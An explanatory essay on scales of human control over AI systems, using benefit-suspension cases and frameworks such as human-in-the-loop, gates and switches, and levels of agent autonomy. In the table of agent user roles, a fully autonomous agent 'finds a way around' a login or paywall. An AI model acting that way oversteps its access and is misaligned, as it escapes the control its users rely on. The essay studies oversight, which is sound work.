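# Levels of human control over AI systems, and why full autonomy raises rights concerns

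## Human control, machine autonomy and the rights at stake

Human control over an AI system means that people can approve, stop, correct or review what the system does. Systems differ widely in how much control they allow. Some produce a recommendation and do nothing until a person accepts it, some act by default while an employee watches, and some run with nobody approving, watching or checking. Engineers, lawyers and philosophers have tried to order these arrangements on a scale. They disagree about whether a system at the far end, which acts on people with no human control at any step, is compatible with those people's freedom, dignity and other rights.

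The disagreement matters in practice because such systems are already used in ordinary administration. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), by the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, describes systems that profile prisoners, flag workers for disciplinary action and scan faces in public without consent. It also describes AI agents, which are pieces of software that make decisions and pursue set objectives, alone or in groups. The committee is concerned partly about scale, because a faulty system can quickly harm many more people than a careless clerk could.

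### One payment, four arrangements

Suppose a benefits agency uses software to check whether claimants have met the conditions of their payment. A woman misses a compulsory appointment because she is in hospital. The software records the absence and can stop her next payment.

In the first version of the agency, the software only proposes the suspension (usually called human-in-the-loop). Her payments continue until an official has opened her file and approved it, so an official who finds out where she was can prevent the harm altogether. In the second, the suspension takes effect by default, but an employee who watches the pending cases can halt it (human-on-the-loop). Whether she can pay her rent depends on that employee noticing her case among the others. In the third, the software suspends the payment at once and staff audit a sample of cases every month. The audit may lead the agency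 to fix the rule, but she has gone without money in the meantime, and if her file falls outside the sample, she may get nothing from the audit. In the fourth, people built the software and switched it on, but no one approves the suspension, can halt it or will check it later.

All four versions could run identical code and make the same mistake. How much control people have therefore depends on the arrangements for using the software as well as on the software itself.

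Agencies operate at several of these levels of control, and they move between them. Michigan's health department uses an AI tool to help employees review food-benefit cases line by line before the money goes out, according to Michigan Advance's *Michigan’s use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026). Britain's Department for Work and Pensions used to suspend every payment that its fraud detector flagged as suspicious. It stopped suspending every flagged payment after feedback from claimants and elected representatives, an official told MPs, according to Big Issue.

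The record from Australia is much fuller. Its Targeted Compliance Framework, in force since 2018, requires job seekers to attend appointments, apply for jobs and complete other tasks in return for income support. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) sets the policy, Services Australia handles the payments, and for most people a private contractor sets the tasks and records any failure. Repeated failures put a person in the "Penalty Zone", where one more failure suspends the payment immediately. Everyone else gets five business days to explain a failure before any suspension. *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), a report by the Commonwealth Ombudsman, which investigates complaints against federal agencies, called the immediate suspension unfair.

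Its best evidence comes from Services Australia's investigations. Between April 2022 and July 2024, the agency investigated 18,170 failures that contractors had reported in the Penalty Zone, and it rejected 27% of them after talking to the job seeker. Medical conditions accounted for about a fifth of the rejections, and confusion about the requirement for another fifth. The 27% shows how often a conversation brought out something missing from the record. It is not an error rate for the software, because contractors' staff had recorded the failures. In the Penalty Zone, the payment had already stopped before the conversation took place.

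### Where people can exercise control

Besides approving or halting what a system does, people can control it earlier, when they design it and decide whether to use it, and later, when they review its results or an affected person appeals.

Design comes first and limits every later stage. *Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights, Democracy, and the Rule of Law* (Leslie, Burr and colleagues, 2021), a primer for the Council of Europe, treats project planning as the start of a system's life, when a team can weigh legal and ethical problems before it has spent anything. Designers also decide which choices later staff will have. An official whose screen offers only "reasonable excuse" and "no reasonable excuse" cannot choose leniency.

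A similar failure occurred in Australia. Until April 2022, the law said that the authorities must reduce or cancel the payment of someone who persistently failed to meet their obligations without a reasonable excuse. Parliament then changed "must" to "may", so that an official had to consider whether the penalty fitted the person's circumstances. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) reports that the agencies did not change their software or procedures. An official still decided only whether the person had a reasonable excuse, and if not, the computer cancelled the payment. Although an official took part, no one made the judgement that the law now required. The department's policy staff had assumed that its lawyers understood the automation, and the lawyers had assumed that the policy staff understood the amendment. The result was 985 unlawful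 cancellations, affecting 964 people.

Control over the decision to deploy is called human-in-command. It covers whether, when and for what purpose an organization uses a system, and includes the power to switch the system off. DEWR's secretary used it in July 2024 to pause the cancellations, though the Commonwealth Ombudsman found a significant delay between the discovery of the problem and the pause. Even then, another 45 people wrongly received automated cancellations under a different section of the same Act.

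During operation, people can approve single outputs, halt them or adjust the system as it runs. Afterwards, they can carry out audits, quality checks and inspections. Both Australian agencies ran quality checks, but for more than two years none of these checks detected the unlawful cancellations. A check that compares cases with the agency's own procedure cannot reveal that the procedure breaks the law.

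Appeal differs from the other points of control because the affected person has to start it. It can fail if she does not know that a decision exists, cannot understand the reasons, cannot find the right office or cannot get by until the answer comes. The Joint Committee heard that people are often unaware that AI is affecting them. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found the Australian agencies' information on reviews and complaints unclear, and noted that job seekers could not obtain a review of the five demerits that lead toward the Penalty Zone. In Britain, *Risky business* (Stevens, 2022) cites an MP whose constituents had lost their payments for as long as eleven months, with little explanation beyond a suspicion of fraud.

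Australia is now rebuilding these controls one at a time. On October 26, 2026, DEWR brought back two of the paused penalties. People have five business days to respond before a suspension, and a contractor must declare that it is satisfied someone refused work before applying a suspension for refusal. The penalties for persistent failures remain on hold. The department's secretary, Duggan, in *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration*, expects them back in early 2027 and cites a government commitment to human involvement in key parts of the process. The Antipoverty Centre (2026), in *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations*, points to more than 80,000 cancellations in one year under the rules that have just returned, and to questions the department has not answered. The new declaration adds a human step, but how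 much judgement it involves depends on what contractors' staff know and how long they spend before making it.

### Two meanings of autonomy

"Autonomy" has two meanings in this debate, and confusing them leads to faulty arguments. A machine's autonomy is how far it acts without human input. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines it as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement. By this definition, autonomy is a design choice, not a measure of ability. A crude script that suspends payments at midnight with nobody watching is far more autonomous than a highly capable agent that asks before every purchase.

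The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) describes personal autonomy as the capacity to be one's own person and to live by reasons and motives that are one's own, not the product of manipulation. According to *Safeguarding Autonomy* (2025), European regulations often use the word "autonomy" although it has no agreed definition, and the rival theories share a common core of self-determination. The paper also links personal autonomy to privacy and fair treatment, on the ground that people need both to decide for themselves how to live.

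Greater machine autonomy does not necessarily mean less personal autonomy. *Robot Autonomy vs. Human Autonomy* (2021) argues that social robots could strengthen people's autonomy as well as inhibit or disrespect it. If the benefits agency's software renewed the woman's payment every month without an official's approval, it would act with high machine autonomy and leave her freer to plan her life. Software that cuts off her payment with no one to hear her explanation is just as independent of human input, but it leaves her unable to influence a decision about her life. Anyone who argues that autonomous machines threaten personal autonomy therefore has to explain how they do so in the case at hand.

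### The people involved

The definition of machine autonomy in terms of the *user* leaves someone out, since the woman in hospital never touches the software. Five roles keep the positions apart:

- The provider develops the system and puts it on the market.
- The deployer uses it under its own authority. Here that is the agency, which is also the provider if it built the software itself.
- The overseer is the person whose job is to watch the running system and intervene when necessary.
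- The user operates the system or works with its output, like the caseworker who reads the flags.
- The affected person is the one whom the decision concerns.

Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, take their definitions of provider and deployer from the European Union's AI Act and apply them to thousands of recorded incidents in which AI caused harm. (The Australian documents use "provider" in a different sense, for the employment contractors.) Earlier research that they review found that the people harmed are often not the system's users. In one of their examples, the users were people searching on Google, but a change to its search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60 to 80%.

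The roles also differ in power. Allmendinger and colleagues write that those subject to AI bear the harm, while providers and deployers are the ones who can prevent it. The Joint Committee on Human Rights also complains that large developers pass liability on to deployers, who often have fewer resources and are worse placed to spot a risk. An overseer at a small agency may therefore be formally responsible for a system that only its developer can change.

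### What a right is, and when others may limit it

A right is a claim that one person holds against others, who have a duty to honor it. If the woman has a right to a hearing, the agency has a duty to give her one. Some rights are legal, meaning a court or another authority can enforce them. Others are moral, and their defenders hold that they bind people whether or not any statute mentions them. Both kinds appear in arguments about AI, so it helps to ask which kind a writer means.

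Legal protection also depends on who uses the system. The Equality and Human Rights Commission's *How are your rights protected?* explains that Britain's Human Rights Act binds public authorities and other bodies that perform public functions, but does not directly bind private companies doing private business. A benefits office could therefore face a claim under the Act for using suspension software, while a bank using the same software might not, though other laws may still apply to the bank.

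A few rights are absolute. No public authority can ever justify torture, and Citizens Advice's *When can a public authority interfere with your human rights?* lists the right to hold religious or other beliefs as absolute too. Most rights can be limited in some circumstances. The state may imprison someone after a court has convicted and sentenced them, and it may restrict speech that encourages racial hatred. For rights that the state can restrict in the public interest, the Scottish Human Rights Commission's *Key Rights Explained* says to consider whether the restriction has a legal basis, serves a legitimate aim and goes no further than necessary. Protecting public money is a legitimate aim for a benefits agency, but suspending a benefit instantly goes further than necessary if giving five days' notice would protect the money about as well.

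Critics who claim that full autonomy violates an absolute right only have to show that the violation occurs. If the right can be limited, they must also show that the system's speed, savings or consistency do not justify the harm to people.

Six rights come up most often:

- Freedom is the ability to run one's own life, though philosophers disagree about whether a power that nobody uses against you already reduces it.
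- Dignity requires others to treat a person as someone whose reasons count, and some writers hold that nothing can outweigh it.
- Fair procedure entitles people to know the case against them and to answer it before an impartial decision-maker.
- An effective remedy is a real way to put a wrong right, for instance by restoring the payment and compensating the loss.
- Equality forbids worse treatment on grounds such as race or disability.
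- Privacy protects personal information, including the bank and medical records that an eligibility check may draw on.

These rights can conflict. When a human reviewer reads the woman's hospital letter, the procedure becomes fairer but her medical history becomes less private. A breach may also be visible only across many cases. First Nations people made up 46% of those whose payments the Australian agencies unlawfully cancelled, compared with an average of 16% of the people using the employment service. These figures alone are not enough to establish whether the gap arose in the software, the contractors' reports or the obligations themselves.

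### The two questions

Anyone assessing an AI system has to find out how much human control it permits and whether the lack of control wrongs anyone.

The level of human control over a system does not determine whether it wrongs anyone. An email filter discards junk without human approval, and hardly anybody would say that it wrongs the senders. In the Australian cancellations, an official judged every excuse, but the agencies still acted unlawfully toward 964 people. Establishing the level of control requires facts about who can do what, at which point, and with what effect on the outcome. Judging whether someone has been wronged requires those facts too, along with an argument about what the provider, the deployer and the overseer owe to the person affected.

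## How to place a system on a scale of human control

The benefits agency's four arrangements form a rough scale, from an official's approval to no human control. Engineers developed a more detailed scale for undersea robots in the 1970s, and researchers still cite it. Policy documents mostly describe people as "in", "on" or "out of" the loop instead. The engineers' scale and the loop terms can both help classify a real system, but only if the person using them knows what they leave out.

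### Ten levels for a single decision

Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed ways of operating underwater vehicles by remote control. Nobody could yet build a robot that did such work alone, so they set out the ways a person and a computer could share it. Their table was three pages long, but later authors usually cut it down to a list of ten levels, as Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011) point out in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*. The list is below, with the woman's missed appointment as the example.

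| Level | What the computer does | The missed appointment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | An official finds the absence and decides what to do |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options | The screen lists every response the rules allow |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | The screen shows a warning and a suspension |
| 4 | Suggests one option | The screen recommends a suspension |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if a person approves | The payment stops once an official clicks "approve" |
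| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | The payment stops on Friday unless an official objects |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs a person | The payment stops and an official gets a notice |
| 8 | Acts, and informs a person only if asked | An official finds out only by looking up the file |
| 9 | Acts, and itself determines whether to inform anyone | The software reports only the cases it selects |
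| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to people | The payment stops and no official has any say |

In his later book, *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, Sheridan explains that the scale was a response to the popular belief that a system was either automated or not. He and Verplank never intended it as a guide for designers, though critics have faulted it for failing as one. Their original heading limited the scale to "a single elemental decisive step", but Johnson and colleagues complain that researchers later applied it to whole machines and teams.

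The scale also changes what it measures at level 7. Each step up to level 6 reduces what a person contributes or can prevent. From level 7 onward the computer always acts first, and the steps differ mainly in what people find out afterwards. The woman loses her payment at the same moment at levels 7 to 10, although an official who receives a notice has a better chance of restoring it soon.

A computer can have more power at a lower level of the scale than at a higher one. Johnson and colleagues ask who is really in charge when a computer filters the options and the person choosing has no other way to learn about the rest. An official at level 3 whose screen leaves out the lenient option may have less influence than one at level 6 who sees the whole file and has a week to object.

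### A separate level for each function

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, stopped giving a system a single number. They divided its work into four functions, each of which can have its own level. In the benefits agency, the functions might look like this:

- **Gathering information:** the software imports attendance records without help from staff.
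- **Analysing it:** the software works out whether this is the claimant's third absence.
- **Deciding:** an official chooses between a warning and a suspension.
- **Acting:** the software stops the payment as soon as the official has chosen.

This agency has automated three functions almost completely and left the decision to a person. The four-part description shows a reviewer where human judgement enters, which a single number or a label like "semi-automated" would not.

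The scale does not show how the functions affect one another, which is Johnson and colleagues' main objection. The official who chooses between a warning and a suspension can only use what the software has gathered. If it imports attendance records but not hospital letters, the official still makes the decision, but is badly informed. Jamieson and Skraaning, like Kaber, also doubt that such models describe how operators behave in complex systems. The levels are therefore better for describing an arrangement than for predicting how well it will work.

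Shneiderman (2020) objects to a different assumption, that more automation must mean less human control. Shneiderman treats the two as separate dimensions and wants designers to aim for a high level of both. For example, the agency could automate all of its record-keeping and give officials the time and authority to overrule any suspension. A single scale from full human control to full automation cannot represent that combination.

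### What people have meant by "the loop"

The loop in "human in the loop" was originally a control loop, in which a machine keeps measuring its own results and correcting them, as a thermostat does. In *Human Where?*, Anderson and Fort (2022) searched old reports and papers to find out how people became part of it. The earliest published use of the phrase they found is in a 1958 report from the US Naval Research Laboratory, but Birmingham and Taylor had already discussed human operators in such systems in 1954. The early work was largely about aiming missiles.

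Birmingham and Taylor were troubled by how people adapt. An operator will compensate for a badly designed control, which is convenient for the designer but makes the operator hard to describe with an equation. They recommended keeping the operator's task as simple as possible, ideally no more complex than an amplifier's, and replacing the operator with a mechanism wherever feasible. A person in this kind of loop was a component of the machine rather than a safeguard against it. Engineers also wanted people to monitor machines for safety, and by 1963 "in the loop" could mean that as well.

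In *Human Control over Automation*, Koulu (2020) traces human control to aviation research. In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts published a list of eleven statements about what people and machines each do better, with judgement and improvisation assigned to people and speed and calculation to machines. The Apollo program adopted this division of labor, partly for political reasons, since a skilled astronaut at the controls made a good contrast with a supposedly over-automated Soviet rival. Koulu criticizes European AI policy for still setting people against machines in this way and overlooking decades of research on how poorly people supervise machines.

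Meanwhile, the phrases spread and changed meaning. Anderson and Fort found authors using "in the loop" for a hidden operator behind an interface that seemed automatic (1985), for someone training an algorithm (1993) and for anyone with any involvement. "On the loop" first appeared in 2000, in work on devices that let people feel virtual museum objects. By 2011 it referred to someone monitoring software that planned drone missions, and a year later to someone actively guiding such software.

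"Out of the loop" is the least consistently used of the terms. Joseph Shea, who managed the Apollo program, called it a catchphrase in 1963. In 1988 it was military jargon for removing people from a control system entirely, but a 2008 paper on ships used it for crews who could still take back control. A 2018 definition for cars includes a driver who is steering but not watching the road. A report that a system runs with people "out of the loop" may therefore mean that people have no part in controlling it, or that someone is controlling it without paying attention.

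The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI tried to put the terms in order in its 2019 ethics guidelines:

- Human-in-the-loop is the ability to intervene in every decision cycle of the system.
- Human-on-the-loop is the ability to intervene while people design the system, and to monitor it in operation.
- Human-in-command is the ability to oversee the system's overall activity, including its economic, social, legal and ethical effects, and to decide when and how to use it.

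Anderson and Fort object that the group dropped several established meanings without replacing them, and that its idea of command is so broad that it covers almost any problem an AI system could cause. They add that being able to switch the system off is of limited use when a factory has built the AI deep into its production line. They trace the trouble back to the 1950s, because the terms still combine two incompatible ideas of the human role. One treats the person as a component that engineers try to remove, and the other as an overseer who is supposed to stay and take responsibility.

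One alternative is to rate how far people take part in creating a technology. This scale scores inclusion, guidance and persistence from 1 to 3 each, and gives a safety driver whose main power is a red stop button the lowest mark for the first two. Those marks describe the driver's job fairly, but a pedestrian mostly needs to know whether the button works and whether the driver can press it in time. Participation in development is different from control over an output, so a high score for one cannot substitute for the other.

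Sources define "human-in-the-loop" differently. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) uses it for arrangements in which the person keeps the main authority to decide, such as an official who receives a recommendation from software and then makes the decision. *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (2026) would call that "AI-in-the-loop" and keeps "human-in-the-loop" for systems in which the AI drives the decision and people contribute only at certain points. Spain's public data portal, datos.gob.es (2026), illustrates human-in-the-loop with a benefits office where software drafts the decision and an employee validates and signs it. Anyone who finds the phrase in a contract or policy can clarify it by asking what happens if the person does nothing.

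### Gates and switches

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) offers the clearest classification now available. It is based on what a person's contribution causes rather than how close the person is to the machine.

A person is in the loop of a decision process if the process cannot produce an effective output without that person's contribution. A person is on the loop if the process produces its output by default (when nobody outside the process intervenes), but the person could step in to prevent, change or override that output, or the process itself. Baum and Laux compare the first role to a gate and the second to a switch.

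The difference falls between levels 5 and 6 of the ten-level scale. At level 5 the computer acts if a person approves, and at level 6 it acts unless a person objects in time. The two offices could look identical, with the same software and the same official reading the same files. But if the official is off sick for a week, the cases pile up at level 5 and every claimant keeps her payment, while at level 6 every suspension goes through. Baum and Laux conclude that moving from level 5 to level 6 changes the kind of causal role the person has, although the scale counts it as one more increment. An aviation paper from MITRE, a US research organization, describes modes of automation that differ at the same point, with one requiring the person to concur with the system's action and the next allowing the person only to veto it.

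The distinction between a gate and a switch also settles some awkward cases. If an official watches a suspension go through and chooses not to intervene, the classification depends on whether the agency required a sign-off. An official who must sign off is a gate, even if signing has become routine. If no sign-off was required, the official is a switch, because the suspension would have gone through anyway, though the official might have objected to a bad one. By the same test, the Expert Group's definition of human-in-the-loop looks doubtful, because someone who can intervene in every cycle but does not have to is a switch.

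According to Baum and Laux, a person on the loop can intervene in the AI system, in the tools or conduct of the person in the loop, in the surrounding organization, or in the output before it takes effect. A manager who notices that an official approves everything and reassigns the official is therefore also on the loop.

### When a person can step in

Baum and Laux divide control on the loop into three kinds by timing.

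*Synchronous* control can stop or change an individual output before it takes effect. The employee who watches pending suspensions and can halt one has this kind of control. The delay itself does not matter. Reviewing a week's decisions on Friday still counts if none of them takes effect before then. (If the batch cannot go out until the reviewer signs it, though, their own definition makes the reviewer a gate.)

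*Asynchronous* control comes after the effect and changes what the system does next. The agency's monthly audit is an example.

*Anticipatory* control sets limits before the system acts. The agency might forbid the software to suspend anyone with a current medical certificate, or cap the number of suspensions in a day. Every design choice limits later behavior to some extent, so Baum and Laux add three conditions. The limits must apply to a live decision process and suit a particular use of the system. People must also be able to revise them during the system's life in light of how it behaves, because a choice that nobody can revisit counts as design rather than control.

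Baum and Laux think anticipatory control may still work for AI agents that act too fast, too opaquely or on too large a scale for anyone to correct them case by case. But it protects people less, because a limit set in advance helps the woman only if someone foresaw her kind of case. An employee watching the pending suspensions might notice a hospital letter that no rule mentions.

Reversing a single decision after it has taken effect is common, but it does not fit clearly into any of their three kinds. In an example from datos.gob.es, a bank's software blocks suspicious transactions, and an analyst can review and undo the block. The analyst acts too late to prevent the block and does not change the software's future behavior either. The simplest solution is to treat the reversal as a separate decision process. If no blocked transaction can go through until the analyst acts, the analyst is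 a gate to the remedy, and the analyst's absence now harms the customer. An official who hears appeals against suspensions is in the same position.

### The questions in order

Baum and Laux's distinctions lead to four questions, which are best asked in this order.

1. **Which decision process is it?** Name one output and its effect, such as "stops a claimant's next payment". "The compliance system" is too broad to classify.
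2. **Does the output take effect if nobody acts?** If it does not, the person whose action it needs is in the loop. Find out who that is. A quick check is to ask what happened to the pending cases over the last public holiday.
3. **If it does take effect, can someone intervene first?** If so, that person is on the loop with synchronous control. Note how long they have, what they see and how they stop the output. Johnson and colleagues noticed that one description in the ten-level scheme had the computer warn a person with plenty of time to stop it, but the scheme included no function for stopping. Real systems can have the same gap.
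4. **Can someone change what the system does later?** Reviewing past results and then correcting the system is asynchronous control. Setting and revising limits in advance is anticipatory control. The power to withdraw the whole system belongs here as well, and its holder is in command.

The fourth question still applies when the answer to the second or third identifies a person, because one process can have a gate, a switch and a regular audit. If the answer to the second question is yes and the answers to the third and fourth are no, the system may be fully autonomous. Confirming this takes more evidence, especially for AI agents, which have their own scales.

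The answer to the first question, how to define the process, can change all the later answers. In the unlawful Australian cancellations, for example, an official judged only the job seeker's excuse. If the process is "cancelling a payment", the official was a gate, because no cancellation happened without the official's finding. But if it is "deciding whether cancellation fits this person's circumstances", which the amended law required, nobody contributed anything. Both descriptions are accurate, but only the narrower one shows what was unlawful. It is usually worth defining the process by the judgement the affected person is entitled to, not by the step the software performs.

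### One car, several levels

Baum and Laux use a self-driving car to show why a whole product rarely has a single level of human control. Their car needs a person's confirmation to change lanes, but it picks routes around traffic and brakes in an emergency by itself.

| Decision | If nobody acts | What a person can do | The person's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the destination | The destination stays as it is | Choose or change it | In the loop |
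| Changing lanes | The car stays in its lane | Confirm the change | In the loop |
| Rerouting around traffic | The car takes the new route | Override the route | On the loop, synchronous |
| Emergency braking | The car brakes | Adjust the sensitivity or the trigger distance beforehand | On the loop, anticipatory |

In the braking row, the driver is awake with a foot near the pedal, but the car brakes too quickly for the driver to correct it. On a scale of individual decisions, this looks like full automation. Baum and Laux still find some human control if someone can alter the settings, perhaps within a range fixed by law. That control disappears if the manufacturer locks the settings for the life of the car, even though nothing about the driver has changed. If engineers regularly studied the braking records and updated the software, they would have asynchronous control over the braking.

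This car is "human-in-the-loop" for lane changes and "autonomous" for braking, so people who disagree about which label fits can resolve this by naming the decision they mean. Johnson and colleagues make a similar point about the vehicles in the Urban Challenge, a US contest for driverless cars. The entrants were "fully autonomous" on the course but could not have gone out and bought groceries. Almost any machine is fully autonomous at a small enough task, and even some entrants that failed the course because they could not cope with traffic could follow an empty road unaided.

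Office systems can also have different levels of human control for different functions. A benefits system might wait for approval before it cancels a payment, suspend payments unless someone intervenes, and send warning letters that no one checks. Anyone who gives the whole system one label will probably choose the one that fits its best-supervised function, which may not be the function that does the most harm.

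### When a person is present but has no control

The gate-and-switch test establishes where a person stands in a process, but not whether they do anything useful there. Someone who has to click "approve" on every case is in the loop even if they click by reflex. Baum and Laux acknowledge this and argue that an attentive person on the loop may protect people better than someone in the loop who approves cases without examining them.

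They therefore define an overseer separately, as someone who is systematically prepared and in a position to consciously monitor the system and intervene, to substantially reduce the risks from AI. This definition is close to what European law requires for high-risk systems, and it is much harder to satisfy than the definition of a gate, which requires only that the process wait for someone to press a button.

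Having a person in the loop may achieve little, partly because people can come to depend on the system they are checking. Baum and Laux distinguish *complementary* arrangements, in which a person could reach the same judgement by other means, from *hybrid* ones, in which the judgement depends on how the machine presents things. A judge who reads a risk score alongside the rest of the case is in a complementary arrangement, while a surgeon who sees tissue boundaries only through an augmented-reality display is in a hybrid one, though both are in the loop.

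People on the loop can also become dependent on the system. A clinician who has worked for years with an early-warning system in intensive care may have learned to judge danger by the software's criteria. The clinician can still override its alerts, but is less likely to notice a pattern it misses. This dependence is a matter of degree, and Baum and Laux leave open how to measure it. They treat it as separate from the question of gates and switches, so a classification should record both.

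Agencies also tend to give one person two jobs, so the official who approves suspensions may also be responsible for noticing when the software goes wrong. One person can do both, but someone who has to keep cases moving is badly placed to question the process and has an interest in not finding fault with approvals already given. Where an agency cannot spare a second person for every case, Baum and Laux suggest two partial remedies. The software can show the official where an approval departs from an independent benchmark, and someone outside the team can review patterns across many cases.

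## How to tell whether a system has no human control at any step

Before judging claims about "fully autonomous" systems, an assessor has to establish which human powers are missing. A company that advertises a system this way may mean only that no employee approves each output, while a critic who wants to ban such systems may mean that nobody can switch them off.

### Three senses of "fully autonomous"

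People use the phrase in at least three senses, which the benefits agency can illustrate:

- **Nobody takes part in each decision.** Payments stop by default, though an employee watches the pending cases and can halt one.
- **Nobody can intervene during operation.** Payments stop overnight and no one can halt them, but auditors review the results every month and can have the software changed.
- **Nobody controls any stage after launch.** Payments stop, and no one can halt, review or change anything.

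Each arrangement removes a power that the previous one kept, so an argument against the last may not apply to the first. For example, one argument against full autonomy is that a mistake could continue indefinitely with nobody able to correct it. This is a good argument against software that nobody controls after launch, but an agency that lets payments stop by default can answer that its employee halts bad suspensions and its managers can change bad rules.

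Other arguments apply to all three arrangements. If a claimant is entitled to have a person consider her reasons before she loses her income, all three wrong her, because none requires anyone to open her file.

The phrase is most useful for systems that nobody controls after launch. The other arrangements leave someone on the loop with synchronous, asynchronous or anticipatory control, so they already have clearer names.

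### Why building a system is not the same as controlling it

A system can be fully autonomous even though people designed it and switched it on, because designing a system is not the same as continuing to control it. Suppose the agency bought its software from a firm that has since closed, and nobody left has the password or the source code. The designers' choices would still determine that a missed appointment stops a payment, but the designers could not respond to the woman's hospital letter, because it arrived after they had gone.

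This is why Baum and Laux count limits set in advance as control only while people can still revise them.

The designers remain responsible for the results because they chose to launch a system they cannot stop. Otherwise, a company could escape blame by removing the off-switch.

Complete loss of control is also uncommon, because someone can usually cut the power or cancel a cloud account. A system that a person could realistically stop in this way is not fully autonomous, even if it is poorly supervised. An assessor has to look for human control before concluding that none exists. The assessor can check who holds the administrator's password, who reads the logs, when anyone last changed a setting, and whether those people have the authority to act.

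A program's code can partly show whether a human has control at any step. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, by Stein, Cihon and colleagues, proposes scoring the code that runs an AI agent for its impact and for the oversight it allows. Inspecting code takes few resources and avoids the danger of running the agent, but it does not show how users and agents interact in practice or whether anyone still has the password needed to control the system.

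### Five roles for an agent's user

The user of an AI agent may control some of its steps and not others. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang therefore sort agents into levels by the role left to the user. They imagine one agent researching a report on the use of generative AI in the United States, and keep its model, tools and instructions the same at every level. The roles differ clearly when the agent reaches a source behind a login or paywall.

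| Level and role | What the user can still do | A source behind a login or paywall |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | Plan and direct all the work, with the agent's help on request | The user is doing the research and deals with it |
| 2. Collaborator | Edit the plan, divide up the tasks, change the agent's work or take it over | The agent reports the problem and the user decides whether to get access |
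| 3. Consultant | Give feedback, request changes and pause the agent, but perhaps not take over | The agent asks for the login details |
| 4. Approver | Choose beforehand which actions need approval, supply passwords, approve or reject | The agent asks for the login details and otherwise skips the source |
| 5. Observer | Read the activity log and use an emergency off-switch | The agent finds a way around it |

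An approver can allow or block a few actions but has little influence on the rest, while an observer can only shut the whole system down.

Feng and colleagues call the level 5 agent "fully autonomous", although its user can shut it down. The term fits in the sense that nobody takes part in the agent's decisions. Humans would have no control over it after launch only if it also had no off-switch and nobody used its logs to correct it.

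Another limit of their scale is that it allows the user to be another AI agent. A level 1 agent, the least autonomous kind, does nothing without instructions, but if those instructions come from a second agent that nobody supervises, no person controls either of them. The assessor has to follow the chain of users to a human being and then ask what that person can do.

### Is autonomy a design choice?

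Feng and colleagues argue that developers can choose an agent's autonomy separately from its capability. They also distinguish autonomy from *agency*, the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, which depends partly on the agent's tools. An agent that can use only a calculator has little agency, but it is highly autonomous if it does calculations all day with nobody watching.

Some existing products let people change how much human approval an AI agent needs. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, asks for approval of each action by default, but users can turn these requests off without changing the model. According to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview*, its agents for businesses need human approval by default before they change anything, but the person who sets up the agent can change this setting.

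Usage data also provides some evidence. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) tracks how long Claude Code works before it stops or someone interrupts it. The median stretch is about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile nearly doubled, from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. The increase was smooth across model releases, so better models were probably not the only cause. Users may have come to trust the agent more or given it more ambitious work.

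Still, autonomy and capability are less separate than Feng and colleagues suggest. Few people would leave an agent alone for 45 minutes if it usually failed after five, so capability affects which level of autonomy people are willing to choose. The test they propose for measuring autonomy also mixes the two. An evaluator first runs the agent without help and rates it level 5 if it succeeds often enough. If it fails, the evaluator gradually adds human involvement until it succeeds. An agent designed to wait for approval would correctly fail the first round. But an incompetent agent designed to run entirely alone would also fail, and the test would then rate it as less autonomous than it is in use.

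Users and administrators can change a system's settings, so a classification should record the settings in force and who can change them, rather than rely on the developer's description.

### Does risk rise as people cede control?

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) ranks agents by how much of a program's behavior the AI model determines.

| Level | What the model determines | What people still determine |
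|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about what the program does next | The whole course of the program |
| Router | Which ready-made path the program takes | How each function works |
| Tool call | Which tool to use and with what inputs | What the program does with its tools |
| Multi-step agent | Which functions to run, when, how and whether to continue | Which functions exist |
| Fully autonomous agent | New code, which it writes and runs | Nothing |

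Mitchell and colleagues define a fully autonomous agent as one that can write and run its own code "beyond predefined constraints". Their list of levels omits the condition about constraints, so a programming agent could count as fully autonomous even if its user approves every command. Software that only chooses between "suspend" and "do not suspend" would rank only as a router, even if nobody were watching it. They count the programmers' earlier choices as human control, and the same reasoning leads people to say that no system is fully autonomous. Their scale measures how far an agent can go beyond what its developers wrote, which matters for safety but does not establish whether anyone can stop the agent.

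Mitchell and colleagues' argument for banning fully autonomous agents starts from that loss of predictability. People can write safeguards only for behavior they foresee, and an agent that writes new code can create processes outside those safeguards. Steps that look safe one at a time may combine to cause harm, and an early error can spoil everything that follows. An agent with wide access can do more harm. One connected to a bank account could empty it, and an attacker who hijacks an agent could use any system it can reach. They conclude that risks to people increase as users give up control. They found no clear benefit of full autonomy, and they think agents that remain partly under human control offer a better balance of benefit and risk.

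Mitchell and colleagues apply the same rule to artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI with broadly human abilities. Its proponents hope it could help solve problems such as hunger and climate change. Mitchell and colleagues reply that even then people should always keep some control.

#### The evidence for the trend

Mitchell and colleagues judged how greater autonomy would affect fourteen values, among them accuracy, privacy and safety. For nine, they marked risk as rising with autonomy. For the other five, including efficiency and equity, they thought more autonomy could help or harm. These are reasoned judgements based on research papers, product marketing and news reports, not counts of actual harm. At least one judgement looks doubtful, because they mark humanlike behavior as a risk that grows with autonomy but also write that agents at every level carry it.

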